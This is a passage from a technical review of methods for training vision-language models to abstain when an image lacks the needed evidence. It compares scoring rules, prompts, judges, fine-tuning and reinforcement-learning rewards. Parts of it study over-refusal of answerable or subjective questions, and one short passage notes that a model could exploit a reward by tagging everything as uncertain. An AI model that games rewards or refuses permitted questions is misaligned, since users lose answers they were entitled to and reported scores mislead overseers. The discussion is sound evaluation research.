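None of these scores takes account of how much harm a wrong answer does. A simple way to include it is the penalty rule of Kalai and colleagues, written in terms of what a mistake costs: +1 for a right answer, −*k* for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Answering then earns *c* − *k*(1 − *c*) on average, where *c* is the chance of being right, so it pays only when

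*c* > *k*/(1 + *k*)

It is often easier to think about how bad a mistake would be than about a confidence target. The table shows the rule applied to the three models, with any answer to an unanswerable question counted as wrong.

| Penalty *k* | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds | Never abstains | Always abstains | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 70 | 0 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 5 | 0 | 35 |
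| 1 | 50% | −60 | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | 75% | −320 | 0 | −90 |
| 9 | 90% | −1,100 | 0 | −390 |

The selective model is the best of the three only when *k* is between 0.125 and 1.2. That may be a reasonable penalty for mistakes in captioning holiday photos. For reading doses from medicine bottles, the penalty should surely be much more than 1.2 times the value of a right answer, and a model with a respectable PECS of 0.42 would be worse than no model at all.

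The rule also reverses the result for the model that learned to abstain on its 30 wrong answers. At *k* = 1, its total rises from 10 to 40, while its PECS falls from 0.42 to 0.24. It would also score higher than a model that always abstains, up to *k* = 3. The choice of score depends on whether the project aims to teach a judgement about images or to reduce the harm from wrong answers, and both scores are easy to report.

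When the model abstains, the user may have to take another photograph or ask someone else. If abstaining carries a penalty of *a* points for this reason, the cutoff becomes (*k* − *a*)/(1 + *k*). With *k* = 3 and *a* = 0.2, the model should answer when its chance of being right is above 70%, compared with 75% when there is no penalty for abstaining. The values of *k* and *a* will be rough guesses, but they are still worth writing down before training. If the ranking of two models changes between *k* = 2 and *k* = 4, the choice between them depends on the guess for *k*.

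### The prompt can matter more than the model

The result depends heavily on how the evaluator asks, whichever score is used. He and Chen tested eleven models on the 300 test questions of VAD-R, half of which are unanswerable. The table compares how the models abstained without being prompted with their yes-or-no judgements of whether the image was sufficient.

| Model | Asked directly: abstention recall | Asked directly: false abstention | Asked to judge: unanswerable questions recognised | Asked to judge: answerable questions called unanswerable |
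|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight open models, average | 11.4% | 0.0% | 78.0% | 22.8% |
| Three closed models, average | 16.3% | 2.0% | 94.9% | 31.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 60.3% | 25.8% |
| mPLUG-Owl2-7B | 4.6% | 0.0% | 91.4% | 45.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 8.6% | 0.0% | 81.5% | 25.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 18.5% | 0.0% | 90.1% | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.9% | 0.0% | 89.4% | 9.9% |

He and Chen emphasise the gap in recall, which is 67 points for the open models and 79 for the closed ones. Part of that gap arises because the models are more ready to call any question unanswerable when judging. Subtracting the errors on answerable questions, as PECS does, gives differences of 11 points (direct) and 55 points (judging) for the open models, and 14 and 63 for the closed ones. This reduces the gap to 44 points for the open models and 49 for the closed ones, which is still very large. The correction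 matters more when comparing individual models. mPLUG-Owl2-7B and GPT-5.4 mini recognise about the same share of unanswerable questions, but mPLUG-Owl2-7B also calls nearly half of the answerable ones unanswerable.

The type of question makes a large difference too. When asked directly, all eleven models abstained on fewer than 13% of the unanswerable counting questions. GPT-5.4 mini abstained on 1.6% of them, though it recognised all of them as unanswerable when asked to judge. Qwen2.5-VL-3B abstained on 67% of the questions about where things are but 0% of the counting questions. Counting questions make up 42% of the test set, so a different mix of types would give quite different baseline rates. The test set also has only 150 unanswerable questions, so a measured recall of 22% could easily be 16% or 29% in a larger sample.

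Madhusudhan and colleagues compared two prompts on MM-AQA. The standard prompt doesn't mention abstaining. The other, much sterner prompt tells the model to reply "I Don't Know" if it is unsure, and adds that the user "will be imprisoned and fined" if the model makes mistakes. The table gives results without step-by-step reasoning or confidence ratings. The last column is calculated from the overall abstention rates they report.

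| Questions and model | Standard: answerable, correct | Standard: abstention recall | Stern: answerable, correct | Stern: abstention recall | Stern: false abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exams: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.7% | 1.2% | 59.7% | 41.7% | 5% |
| Exams: GPT-5 | 68.3% | 4.9% | 61.8% | 37.2% | 11% |
| Exams: Qwen 2.5-32B-VL | 50.0% | 4.0% | 47.3% | 18.2% | 2% |
| Documents: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 67.3% | 17.0% | 64.6% | 71.2% | 9% |
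| Documents: GPT-5 | 62.9% | 2.0% | 61.2% | 53.5% | 7% |
| Documents: Qwen 2.5-32B-VL | 58.2% | 3.6% | 59.8% | 37.9% | 7% |

Recall rises sharply in every row, with little loss of correct answers except for GPT-5 on exam questions. On those questions, GPT-5's false abstention rises from about 1% to 11% and its correct answers fall by 6.5 points, so it is probably abstaining on many questions it previously got right.

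The stern prompt both offers "I Don't Know" as a reply and threatens dire consequences, so the experiment can't show how much the threat adds. The threat may not be needed. Madhusudhan and colleagues also tried a calmer prompt, which asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out which evidence was present and which was missing before deciding whether to answer. On exam questions, its recall was 62.8% and it answered 64.3% of the answerable questions correctly, both higher than with the threat. On documents, its recall was also higher (82.8%), but it answered fewer of the answerable questions correctly (46.4%).

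Even asking for a confidence rating can change the result. When GPT-5 had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5 under the standard prompt, and the evaluators counted any rating of 3 or below as abstaining, its recall on documents rose from 2.0% to 58.6% and its accuracy hardly changed. But the user would still receive an answer along with the rating, unless a program withheld the answer.

The same model can thus have a rate of 2%, 54% or 59% on the same questions. A fair test has to use the same prompt before and after training. The main comparison should use the question alone, with the well-prompted original model as a second baseline.

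Madhusudhan and colleagues also compare these results with human experts, using a version of the Matthews correlation coefficient that combines correct answers and correct abstentions into a score of at most 1. They give human experts 0.83 and the best system 0.34. The gap between models and people is probably real, but its size is a guess because no human took the test. The researchers estimated human accuracy from other benchmarks and assumed that experts would catch 98.5% of the unanswerable questions and never abstain on answerable ones. That assumption seems generous, given that human error on a comparable set of unanswerable text questions was about 10.5%.

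### Checking the judge

Scoring also requires a way to decide whether a reply is an abstention. Madhusudhan and colleagues search replies for phrases from a long list. This takes almost no computing time and gives the same result every time, but it can miss an unusual wording or count "I don't know the exact value, but it is about 40" as an abstention. The errors may also differ between prompts, because the stern prompt gives the model a phrase to use and the standard one does not. Some of the near-zero rates in the table may therefore be too low.

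Language models handle varied wording better, but the evidence that they judge reliably is often narrower than it looks. Chandu and colleagues report that Mistral-7B was 98% accurate on 100 examples, compared with 100% for GPT-4 and a person. All 100 were reference answers meaning "I don't know", from the class about missing objects. The check shows that the judge recognises sentences like "I don't see a car", but not how often it mistakes an answer for a refusal or how it handles the long, hedged replies that models write. Even on these easy cases, 98 out of 100 is compatible with a true accuracy of about 93%.

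Pramono and colleagues use three judges from different companies and take the majority verdict. All three agreed on 88.3% to 99.5% of replies, depending on the task and dataset. This is well above chance, which is reassuring, and using a panel reduces the influence of any one model's habits. But judges can agree on the same mistake, so a builder still needs some human labels. The judges see only the text, which is sensible because a judge that looked at the video could misread it in the same way as the model it was grading.

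He and Chen use a single judge, Qwen3.6-27B, which also selected the unanswerable questions and is one of the eleven models they test. Their human audit covered the questions and labels, not the judge's decisions. The judge has to decide whether a reply refuses "because the image does not provide enough evidence", so a reply that corrects a false premise, such as "there is no second sign", might not count.

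They also use a stricter score, content accuracy, in which a second judge checks for the right answer to an answerable question and the right reason for abstaining on an unanswerable one. The two scores can differ widely. One existing method predicts from a model's first output whether a question is unanswerable, and if so starts the reply with "Sorry, this question is unanswerable, because". On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, it chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81.3% of the time, but its content accuracy was only 26.0%, below the unmodified model's 30.0%. Content accuracy should be one of the main scores because an abstention is useful mostly for its reason when a user needs to know whether to turn the bottle or move closer.

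A builder can estimate how much judge errors distort a result. Let *s* be the share of real abstentions that the judge recognises, *f* the share of answers that it wrongly calls abstentions, and *R* the true abstention rate. The measured rate is then

*sR* + *f*(1 − *R*)

With *s* = 95% and *f* = 2%, a true rate of 1.2% is measured as 3.1%, and a true rate of 80% as 76.4%. A low measured baseline rate can therefore be mostly judge error. Subtracting *f* from the measured rate and dividing by *s* − *f* gives the true rate, if *s* and *f* are known well enough. Hand-labelling a few hundred replies gives usable estimates of both.

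Those replies should come from both the untrained and the trained model. Fine-tuning on a few templates teaches a model to abstain in stock phrases that any judge will recognise, while the untrained model expresses doubt in many ways. If the judge misses more of the untrained model's abstentions, some of the measured improvement will come from the change in wording rather than a change in behaviour.

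## Fine-tuning the model on the examples

After checking the examples and fixing the scores, the builder has to choose a training method. Chandu and colleagues tried supervised fine-tuning, R-Tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO) on the same contrastive pairs. The methods differ in which replies they make more or less probable.

### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning gives the model one target reply per example and makes that reply more probable. Take the photograph from which an editing program has removed a red car. The question is "What color is the car?" and the target is "I don't see a car". The model computes a probability for each word of the target, given the image, the question and the target's earlier words. The loss adds up the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

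*L* = −Σ<sub>t</sub> log π(*y*<sub>t</sub> | image, question, *y*<sub>1</sub> … *y*<sub>t−1</sub>)

Here π is the model's probability and *y*<sub>t</sub> is the *t*-th token, which is a word or part of a word. Training adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss, then repeats this with the next examples.

Suppose the untrained model assigns probabilities of 2%, 60%, 50%, 95% and 90% to the five words of the target. The loss is then 5.3, and the first word alone contributes 3.9, because the model is much more likely to start with a colour. Training therefore acts mostly on the choice between starting an answer and starting a refusal. The partner example has the same question, the original photograph and the target "Red", so a model that starts every reply with "I" has a high loss there. To get a low loss on both examples, the model has to use the image.

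### R-Tuning

Supervised fine-tuning on these pairs uses the same targets whatever the model can or can't do. R-Tuning, a method from text-only work, adapts them to one particular model. Chandu and colleagues applied it to images as follows:

1. The untrained model answers every training question.
2. A program compares each reply with the reference answer.
3. Where the reply is wrong, "I don't know" replaces the reference answer.
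4. Supervised fine-tuning on the changed targets follows, with the same loss as before.

R-Tuning is the only one of the three methods that handles questions that the image answers but the model gets wrong. For example, if a photograph shows 23 people and the model counts 17, R-Tuning changes the target from "23" to "I don't know". If the model counts 23, the target stays the same.

One wrong reply is weak evidence that a model can't answer a question. If the model counts the people in an image correctly 60% of the time, a single try will still lead to relabelling in 40% of cases. Asking each question several times and relabelling only when most replies are wrong would be more reliable. The new label should describe the model's limitation, such as "I can't count this crowd reliably", because it would be false to say that the image doesn't show how many people there are.

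### Direct preference optimisation

DPO trains on two replies to the same input, one preferred and one rejected. Chandu and colleagues took both replies from the contrastive pair. For the edited photograph, the preferred reply is "I don't see a car" and the rejected one is "Red". For the original photograph, they are the other way round. The loss is

*L* = −log σ( β · [ log π(*y*<sub>+</sub>)/π<sub>0</sub>(*y*<sub>+</sub>) − log π(*y*<sub>−</sub>)/π<sub>0</sub>(*y*<sub>−</sub>) ] )

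where *y*<sub>+</sub> is the preferred reply, *y*<sub>−</sub> the rejected one and π<sub>0</sub> the model before training. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the model stays to its starting point.

Before training, π and π<sub>0</sub> are the same, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training raises the log probability of "I don't see a car" by 1 and lowers that of "Red" by 3. The bracket is then 4 and the loss falls to 0.51. But the loss would also be 0.51 if the log probability of the preferred reply fell by 1 and that of the rejected reply fell by 5. The model would then be less likely to abstain than before training, and might answer "Silver" instead of "Red". The DPO loss depends only on the difference between these two changes, while the supervised loss falls only if the target itself becomes more probable.

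### The comparison on Qwen-VL-Chat

Chandu and colleagues ran all three methods on Qwen-VL-Chat, an early open model. In the table, "ordinary data" means the instructions and answers about images that LLaVA's developers used to train their models.

| Method | Training data | F1 on unanswerable questions | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | None | 66.1 | 63.9% | 0.79 |
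| Confidence threshold | None | 73.4 | 66.9% | 0.62 |
| Supervised | Ordinary | 61.6 | 62.6% | 0.68 |
| Supervised | Synthetic | 85.5 | 78.6% | 0.31 |
| Supervised | Both | 86.1 | 79.7% | 0.37 |
| R-Tuning | Ordinary | 71.4 | 67.1% | 0.75 |
| R-Tuning | Synthetic | 85.8 | 78.3% | 0.37 |
| R-Tuning | Both | 85.4 | 77.6% | 0.29 |
| DPO | Synthetic | 74.3 | 69.3% | 0.78 |
| DPO | Synthetic and general preferences | 70.3 | 67.0% | 0.75 |

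Supervised fine-tuning on ordinary data lowered F1, which fits the view that ordinary training favours answering. Fine-tuning on LRV, a dataset that includes instructions about objects that aren't in the picture, lowered it more, to 54.7. So the gain from the synthetic data doesn't come from extra training alone, or from just any data about absent objects.

R-Tuning and supervised fine-tuning scored nearly the same on the synthetic data, but this comparison is unfair to R-Tuning. Like PECS, the benchmark penalises abstaining on answerable questions even when the model would have got them wrong, and R-Tuning trains the model to abstain on those questions. R-Tuning probably changed many training targets. The untrained model's F1 and accuracy imply that it scored at most about 78% on the answerable test questions. If it did no better on the training questions, R-Tuning turned roughly a fifth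 or more of the answerable targets into "I don't know". A fair test would count how many of the abstentions on answerable questions replaced wrong answers.

The effect of relabelling is clearer with the ordinary data. On the same questions, R-Tuning reached an F1 of 71.4 and supervised fine-tuning reached 61.6, so relabelling the model's own mistakes added about 10 points without any purpose-built unanswerable questions. Most of the remaining increase to 85 came from the synthetic pairs.

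### Why DPO may have lagged

DPO did little better than a confidence threshold. One likely reason is that its loss can fall without making abstention more probable. Another is that the preferred and rejected replies in a pair belong to different questions or different images.

The problem is worst for the caption-based classes, where the two questions differ. For "How many calories in this meal?", the rejected reply is "English meal", the answer to the partner question. The model was already unlikely to answer a question about calories with a cuisine. DPO can reduce the loss by making "English meal" even less likely, without making "About 600 calories" less likely. For the inpainted pairs, the rejected reply "Red" does answer the right question, but a model that hallucinates a car in the edited photograph may well say it is white.

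If mismatched questions were the main cause, DPO should do better on inpainted pairs. With DPO, F1 rose by 9.3 points on the epistemic classes, which include the inpainted one, and by 6.6 on the aleatoric classes, which are all caption-based. With supervised fine-tuning, it rose by about 19 on both. The difference between DPO's two gains is in the expected direction but too small to be conclusive, especially since two of the three epistemic classes are also caption-based. A better design would use the model's own wrong guess as the rejected reply. Chandu and colleagues also applied DPO to the chat model without first using supervised fine-tuning to make abstention a common reply.

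Overconfident guesses can't account for all of DPO's calibration error of 0.78. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) found that a version of the text-only model Llama 3.1 8B was markedly overconfident after DPO. But here, an F1 of 74.3 means that the model abstained on at least 59% of the unanswerable questions, so wrong guesses could add at most 0.41 to the error, even if the model was fully confident in each. The rest must come from correct replies in which it had little confidence.

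This may be partly an effect of the measurement, which asks the model whether its own reply is correct. If the reply is "I don't know", a model could reasonably answer no, since "I don't know" doesn't answer the question. The fall from 0.79 to 0.31 with supervised fine-tuning therefore partly means that the model learned to label "I don't know" as correct, so it is weaker evidence that users could rely on the model's confidence in its answers.

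### Four training methods on newer models

Suresh and colleagues repeated the comparison in October 2026 with three newer models and the unanswerable questions of MoHoBench. They added two methods, ORPO and SimPO, that also learn from preferred and rejected replies. ORPO adds a preference term to the supervised loss, so it still raises the probability of the preferred reply directly. SimPO trains the model to give the preferred reply a higher average log probability per word than the rejected one, by a set margin. It has no supervised term, and unlike DPO it doesn't compare the model with the original.

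The researchers fine-tuned the model on 10,000 examples and tested it on 900 questions about 176 other images. The table shows how often each model refused to answer without being told to. "Mixed" replies contain both refusal language and an attempt to answer.

| Training | InternVL3-2B: refused | Mixed | InternVL3-8B: refused | Mixed | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: refused | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
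| None | 13.9% | 1.8% | 26.6% | 1.6% | 34.7% | 2.4% |
| Supervised | 87.7% | 27.9% | 90.3% | 17.1% | 94.9% | 17.7% |
| ORPO | 83.9% | 33.2% | 87.3% | 13.4% | 94.2% | 22.3% |
| DPO | 40.4% | 2.1% | 31.1% | 1.0% | 88.7% | 24.1% |
| SimPO | 20.0% | 2.8% | 27.7% | 1.7% | 38.9% | 2.6% |

The two methods with a supervised term raised the refusal rate to between 84% and 95% on every model. The purely comparative methods mostly had small effects, as DPO did for Chandu and colleagues. This supports the explanation that a comparative loss trains abstention too weakly, but DPO on Qwen2.5-VL-7B is a large exception. The training settings may also have differed. DPO normally needs at least as much memory as supervised fine-tuning, because it processes two replies per example, yet the DPO runs used 12.5 to 26.4 GB and the others 42 to 48 GB. Supervised fine-tuning was the fastest method, at 30 to 75 minutes,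 while DPO took from 49 minutes to almost four hours.

Mixed replies, which say the image lacks the answer but guess anyway, inflate the high refusal rates. One might read "The image doesn't show what he is thinking, but he is probably pleased with the result." When Suresh and colleagues also told the supervised InternVL3-2B to refuse if the image lacked evidence, the judge model counted 99.7% of its 900 replies as refusals. But 277 of the replies were mixed, and the judge classed at least 274 of those as refusals, although its instructions define a reply that commits to an answer as an attempt. If mixed replies don't count as refusals, the rate falls to about 69%. A guess may be harmless when the question is about someone's mood, but when it is about a hidden dose, guessing is the failure that the training was supposed to remove.

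Some of the refusals are also debatable, because many users would prefer a considered opinion on subjective or philosophical questions. These make up a third of the test questions (305), and the untrained models refused only 1% to 6% of them. To reach an overall refusal rate of 87.7%, the trained model must have refused at least 194 of them.

Suresh and colleagues checked for excessive refusal in two ways. None of the trained models refused any of 176 requests to explain what is in an image, and accuracy on 650 MMMU exam questions changed by at most about two points. These checks would catch a model that refuses everything, but not one that refuses every specific question about a photograph, because requests for a description don't ask about a missing detail and the exam questions look nothing like the training data. MoHoBench has no matched answerable questions, as Suresh and colleagues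 acknowledge, so the experiment can't show whether the models learned to judge evidence or just to refuse a style of question.

They also tried two ways of increasing refusal without training. The first was an instruction to refuse when the image lacked evidence. It raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate from 34.7% to 65.0% when placed before the question, and to 79.9% when placed after. For the two InternVL models, the instruction worked better before the question. The second was to shift the model's internal activity towards a pattern typical of questions it naturally refuses. This raised the refusal rate by only 1 to 15 percentage points, but it worked under every instruction they tried and did not cause the model to refuse any description requests.

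### What the target reply should say

The results of supervised fine-tuning depend heavily on the wording of the targets. He and Chen trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on VAD-R with short and detailed targets, each with and without written reasoning before the reply. Short targets pair brief answers with bare refusals such as "I cannot answer". Detailed targets pair full answers with refusals that name the missing evidence. The last column subtracts false abstention from recall, as PECS does.

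| Target | Abstention recall | False abstention | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 13.3% | 0.0% | 13.3 |
| Short | 28.0% | 2.0% | 26.0 |
| Short, with reasoning | 73.3% | 18.7% | 54.7 |
| Detailed | 63.3% | 8.0% | 55.3 |
| Detailed, with reasoning | 65.3% | 12.0% | 53.3 |

Bare refusals taught the model little, probably because "I cannot answer" is the same for every unanswerable question, so once the model has started the phrase, the rest teaches it nothing about the image. A target such as "the billboard is too far away to read" rewards the model for finding the billboard and noticing its size. Naming the missing evidence in this way doubled the difference between the two rates. Adding reasoning to the short targets also doubled it, but doing both brought no further gain.

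The three better formats are practically tied because their differences are similar and the test has only 150 questions of each kind, but the models trained on them behave quite differently. Detailed targets without reasoning are the best default because they cause the fewest false abstentions of the three and give the user a reason with the least text.

The reason has to be true for this to work. Someone who makes an example by damaging or hiding the evidence knows what is missing and can write it into the target. When the question was written from a caption, a model or a person has to look at the photograph to find the reason. He and Chen had a model write the reasons for their additional examples from VizWiz.

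None of the comparisons so far includes targets that ask for clarification or list the readings of an ambiguous question, so they provide no evidence on how well models learn to ask, or whether they start asking about clear questions. To discourage needless clarifying questions, each example with a clarifying target needs a paired example whose question has only one reading. If the photograph has two giraffes, "Which giraffe do you mean?" is a good reply to "What is the giraffe doing?" but not to "What is the giraffe on the left doing?"

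When only part of an answer is uncertain, a refusal also withholds the rest. Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching VLMs to Admit Uncertainty in OCR from Lossy Visual Inputs*, trained a model to transcribe degraded documents and tag the uncertain parts. The model maintained its transcription accuracy, and its tags reached an F1 of 0.685. On a blurred medicine label, such a model could give the drug's name and mark only the dose as unreadable.

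The target response should end after the refusal, whatever its format, because a refusal followed by a best guess trains the model to produce mixed replies. Rep2Act, He and Chen's own method, addresses this by making the model commit to answering or abstaining before it writes the rest of its reply.

### Mixing in ordinary questions

A model that trains only on questions about missing evidence can lose some of its ability to answer other questions. After supervised fine-tuning on the synthetic data alone, Qwen-VL-Chat's score on VQAv2 fell from 73.0 to 69.8. With LLaVA's data mixed in, it was 77.3, the same as with LLaVA's data alone. The effect was larger for LLaVA-1.5-7B, which scored 50.0 on VQAv2 with the synthetic data alone and 77.4 with both datasets. Chandu and colleagues added the synthetic data to this model at an earlier stage, when it first learns to follow instructions.

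Mixing in ordinary data hardly affected abstention, and Qwen-VL-Chat's F1 rose slightly, from 85.5 to 86.1. But calibration error also rose, from 0.31 to 0.37 for Qwen-VL-Chat and from 0.41 to 0.64 for LLaVA, perhaps because almost every ordinary example trains the models to answer directly. With R-Tuning, mixing lowered the error from 0.37 to 0.29. In that case the ordinary data also contained "I don't know" targets, so relabelling the model's mistakes there may prevent the rise in calibration error.

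The added data can also introduce a new shortcut. He and Chen added equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable examples to VAD-R's training questions, but all 1,703 answerable ones came from ScienceQA, a collection of school science questions, and all 1,703 unanswerable ones came from VizWiz. A model can therefore get all the added examples right by answering questions about science diagrams and abstaining on poor phone photographs. Taking both answerable and unanswerable questions from VizWiz would remove this cue.

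The mixture also affects how likely the model is to treat a question as unanswerable. Half the questions in contrastive pairs are unanswerable. Adding ordinary questions lowers that share, and the builder can adjust how many to add using a validation set with a realistic mix of answerable and unanswerable questions.

A small drop in average accuracy can hide a larger loss of correct answers. In *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, Zhang (2026) first trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to answer MM-UPD's ordinary questions, then compared ways of adding abstention. Plain supervised fine-tuning on refusals raised correct abstention from 54.6% to 87.5%. Of 5,626 answerable questions, the model now got 140 wrong that it had previously answered correctly. Accuracy on these questions fell by only 1.9 percentage points because the model also corrected 33 earlier mistakes.

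Training doesn't always cause those losses. On 912 answerable questions about diagrams from another collection, the same model lost four correct answers and gained five. Every question in the experiment also offered "none of the above", so the result may not hold when the model has to abstain without being given that option. Anyone who has saved the model's replies from before training can still use this method of counting to list exactly which correct answers were lost and check whether they have something in common.

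### Reinforcement learning with a price on errors

Supervised fine-tuning makes one reply more probable, but doesn't distinguish between harmless and dangerous alternatives to it. Reinforcement learning can make this distinction because the model generates several replies to each question, a program gives each a reward, and training makes the replies with high rewards more probable.

*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), a text-only study, uses the penalty rule of Kalai and colleagues as its reward, with λ as the penalty for a wrong answer. TruthRL, another text-only method, sets λ to 1, and *TIAR* (2026) points out that this fixes the cutoff for answering at a 50% chance of being right. *TIAR* criticises this cutoff for treating all questions as equally difficult, and proposes varying the reward for abstaining with the model's success rate. But a fixed cutoff is right if a mistake is equally bad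 on easy and hard questions. With a fixed cutoff, the model already abstains more on hard questions because it is less likely to answer them correctly.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the reward for errors at −1 and varies the reward *r* for abstaining, which gives a cutoff of (1 + *r*)/2. This can be equivalent to varying the penalty for errors. For example, halving the rewards 1, 0 and −3 for correct answers, abstentions and errors, then adding 0.5 to each, gives 1, 0.5 and −1. Both sets have a cutoff of 75%. They also produce the same training signal under GRPO, a common training algorithm, because it subtracts the average reward of the replies to a question and divides by their standard deviation.

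The same calculation shows how training can go wrong. Suppose λ is 1 and a model gives eight replies to a hard question: one right, five wrong and two abstentions. The average reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71. The right answer gets a training signal of +2.1, each abstention gets +0.7 and each wrong answer gets −0.7. Training reinforces abstention because most attempts fail, even though the model could still learn to answer. Once all eight replies are abstentions, every signal is zero and learning stops. *KARL* (2026), also text-only, describes this collapse early in training as an "abstention trap".

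Training can't reinforce abstention if the model never abstains. LLaVA-1.5-13B would probably have this problem, since it abstained on none of VAD-R's unanswerable questions when asked directly. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cites text-only experiments in which Jha and colleagues reported such limits on exploration in open-ended tasks. The usual remedy is a short round of supervised fine-tuning on abstentions.

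Contrastive pairs allow a more precise reward than the text-only studies use, because the builder knows which questions are unanswerable. Abstaining could earn +1 on those and 0 on answerable ones. Let *q* be the chance that a question is unanswerable and *p* the chance that the model answers correctly if it is answerable. With +1 for correct answers and −1 for errors, answering earns 2(1 − *q*)*p* − 1 on average and abstaining earns *q*. If *p* is 90%, the model should abstain once *q* exceeds 29%. If abstaining always earned 0, the cutoff would be 44%. Giving full credit for correct abstention makes the model more cautious, and the builder should account for this when setting the penalty for errors.

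The grader matters more in reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning, because the model learns whatever earns the reward. If the grader counts replies that refuse and then guess as refusals, as the judge used by Suresh and colleagues often did, training will produce more of them. The reward should count these replies as answers. Guan and colleagues, who also used reinforcement learning, studied how the reward settings prevent a model from exploiting the reward. In their task, for example, a model could try to avoid missing any errors by tagging all the text as uncertain.

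Their work is multimodal but is about transcribing documents, and all the studies of three-way rewards described above use text. It is still unknown whether such rewards teach a VLM to notice a hidden label better than supervised fine-tuning does.

### Training the model to state its confidence

A model that either answers or abstains has the cutoff built in. If it states a confidence instead, each application can choose its own. In the text-only method RLCR, the model writes an answer and a confidence *c*, and the reward combines correctness with a Brier score:

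*R* = *y* − (*c* − *y*)²

where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer at 80% confidence earns 0.96, and a wrong one loses 0.64. As with the Brier score alone, the best confidence to state is the true chance of being right, *p*, and the expected reward is then *p*². The model therefore gains from stating its confidence accurately and from being right more often.

Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that scoring each reply separately pushes confidence towards 0 or 1. The reward itself doesn't favour extreme confidence, but the problem can be serious in practice. If a model states 100% confidence on most questions and 10% of those answers are wrong, no confidence cutoff keeps the error rate below 5%, so the share of questions it can answer within that limit is zero.

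Their alternative, CARE, compares replies across questions:

1. Collect the model's recent answers to many questions and sort them by confidence.
2. Find the lowest cutoff that keeps the share of errors among the accepted answers within a chosen tolerance.
3. Reward right answers above the cutoff and wrong answers below it, and penalise the reverse. The reward grows with the distance from the cutoff.
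4. Repeat for several tolerances, and add a reward for using varied confidence values.

Suppose five answers have confidences of 0.95, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and the ones at 0.8 and 0.6 are wrong. With no errors allowed, the cutoff is 0.9, so the wrong answer at 0.8 falls below it and earns a small reward. With 25% errors allowed, the cutoff is 0.7, so the same answer is above it and receives a penalty. Training under both tolerances teaches the model to rank correct answers above wrong ones, so that a cutoff can separate them.

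On mathematics problems, the model trained with CARE could answer 42.4% of questions with an error rate of at most 5%, compared with 0.8% under RLCR, while accuracy stayed at 73.1%. Some of that gain probably comes from breaking ties between answers with the same stated confidence. When Rodriguez and Rohrbach tested the mathematics-trained models on general knowledge and reasoning, the share was 15.9% with CARE and 4.9% with RLCR, but accuracy was lower with CARE, at 53.6% compared with 56.6%.

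These experiments all used text. With images, a low confidence score could mean that a bottle's label faces the wall or that the model can't read small print. Turning the bottle would help only in the first case. A VLM trained to state its confidence should therefore still name the missing evidence.

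## Training the model to act on uncertainty it already represents

A VLM that states a dose when the label is hidden may have failed to detect that the label is hidden, or it may have detected this and answered anyway. These failures call for different training data. In the first case, the model has to learn to detect that information is missing, which probably takes many varied examples. In the second, it already represents that the information is missing and only needs enough examples to learn to reflect that in its answer.

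The large gap on VAD-R between models' yes-or-no judgements and their ordinary replies supports the second explanation. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their simulated rooms. Models were good at telling whether an object was visible, but often answered questions about the position or size of fully hidden objects. GPT-5-mini replied "Cannot determine" to only 8.4% of those questions. Still, asking a model about visibility may prompt it to check something it would otherwise ignore. Researchers therefore look at the model's internal activity to find out what it registers when it is just answering an ordinary question.

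### What a probe can and can't show

At each layer, a VLM represents every token as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Researchers usually take the hidden state at the end of the prompt, just before the reply begins. A linear probe multiplies each number *h*<sub>i</sub> by a weight *w*<sub>i</sub> and adds up the results:

score = *w*<sub>1</sub>*h*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*h*<sub>2</sub> + … + *b*

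A program chooses the weights so that answerable questions in a labelled training set score high and unanswerable ones score low, then tests them on other questions. A weighted sum is too simple to interpret a photograph, so if it separates answerable from unanswerable questions in the test, the model's layers must already have computed most of the information needed to tell them apart.

He and Chen use an even simpler version. They average the hidden states of the answerable training questions (*μ*<sub>A</sub>) and of the unanswerable ones (*μ*<sub>U</sub>), and score a new question by where it falls along the line between the two averages:

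*z* = (*h* − *c*) · (*μ*<sub>A</sub> − *μ*<sub>U</sub>) / ‖*μ*<sub>A</sub> − *μ*<sub>U</sub>‖

Here *c* is the midpoint, so a positive score means "answerable".

A probe will pick up any difference between two sets of examples, including irrelevant ones. When Pramono and colleagues trained and tested probes on the same kind of physics video, the probes reached an AUROC of 1.0 from the first layer, probably because the two sets look different. For example, only one has a wall in front of the action. The researchers therefore rely on probes trained on one kind of example and tested on another.

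Even if a probe is accurate, the model may not use the information when it replies. A probe may also miss information that is present, because the information may be in a form that a weighted sum can't extract.

### Evidence that models often register missing evidence

On VAD-R, He and Chen computed the line between the averages from Qwen2.5-VL-3B's hidden states while it was judging whether the image was sufficient. They then used that line to score hidden states from when it was only answering the question. The AUROC was 90.0%, compared with 92.0% for the hidden states from judging. For the 7B model, the figures were 94.0% and 94.5%. The models therefore seem to represent answerability in much the same way whether or not they are asked about it.

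A linear probe on the 3B model's hidden states classified roughly nine in ten development questions correctly, while the model's own yes-or-no judgements were right on 74.7% of the test questions. But the comparison favours the probe, which could learn what VAD-R counts as enough evidence by training on 1,226 labelled examples. He and Chen also report probe results from the layers that did best on those same development questions, which makes the results slightly too high.

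TRAPSBench, the benchmark by Pramono and colleagues, gives broader evidence. A physics simulator produced its 1,404 pairs, each with an answerable and an unanswerable version of a scene. There are three kinds of unanswerability:

- **Occlusion (202 pairs).** An opaque wall hides the outcome, such as where a rolling ball ends up.
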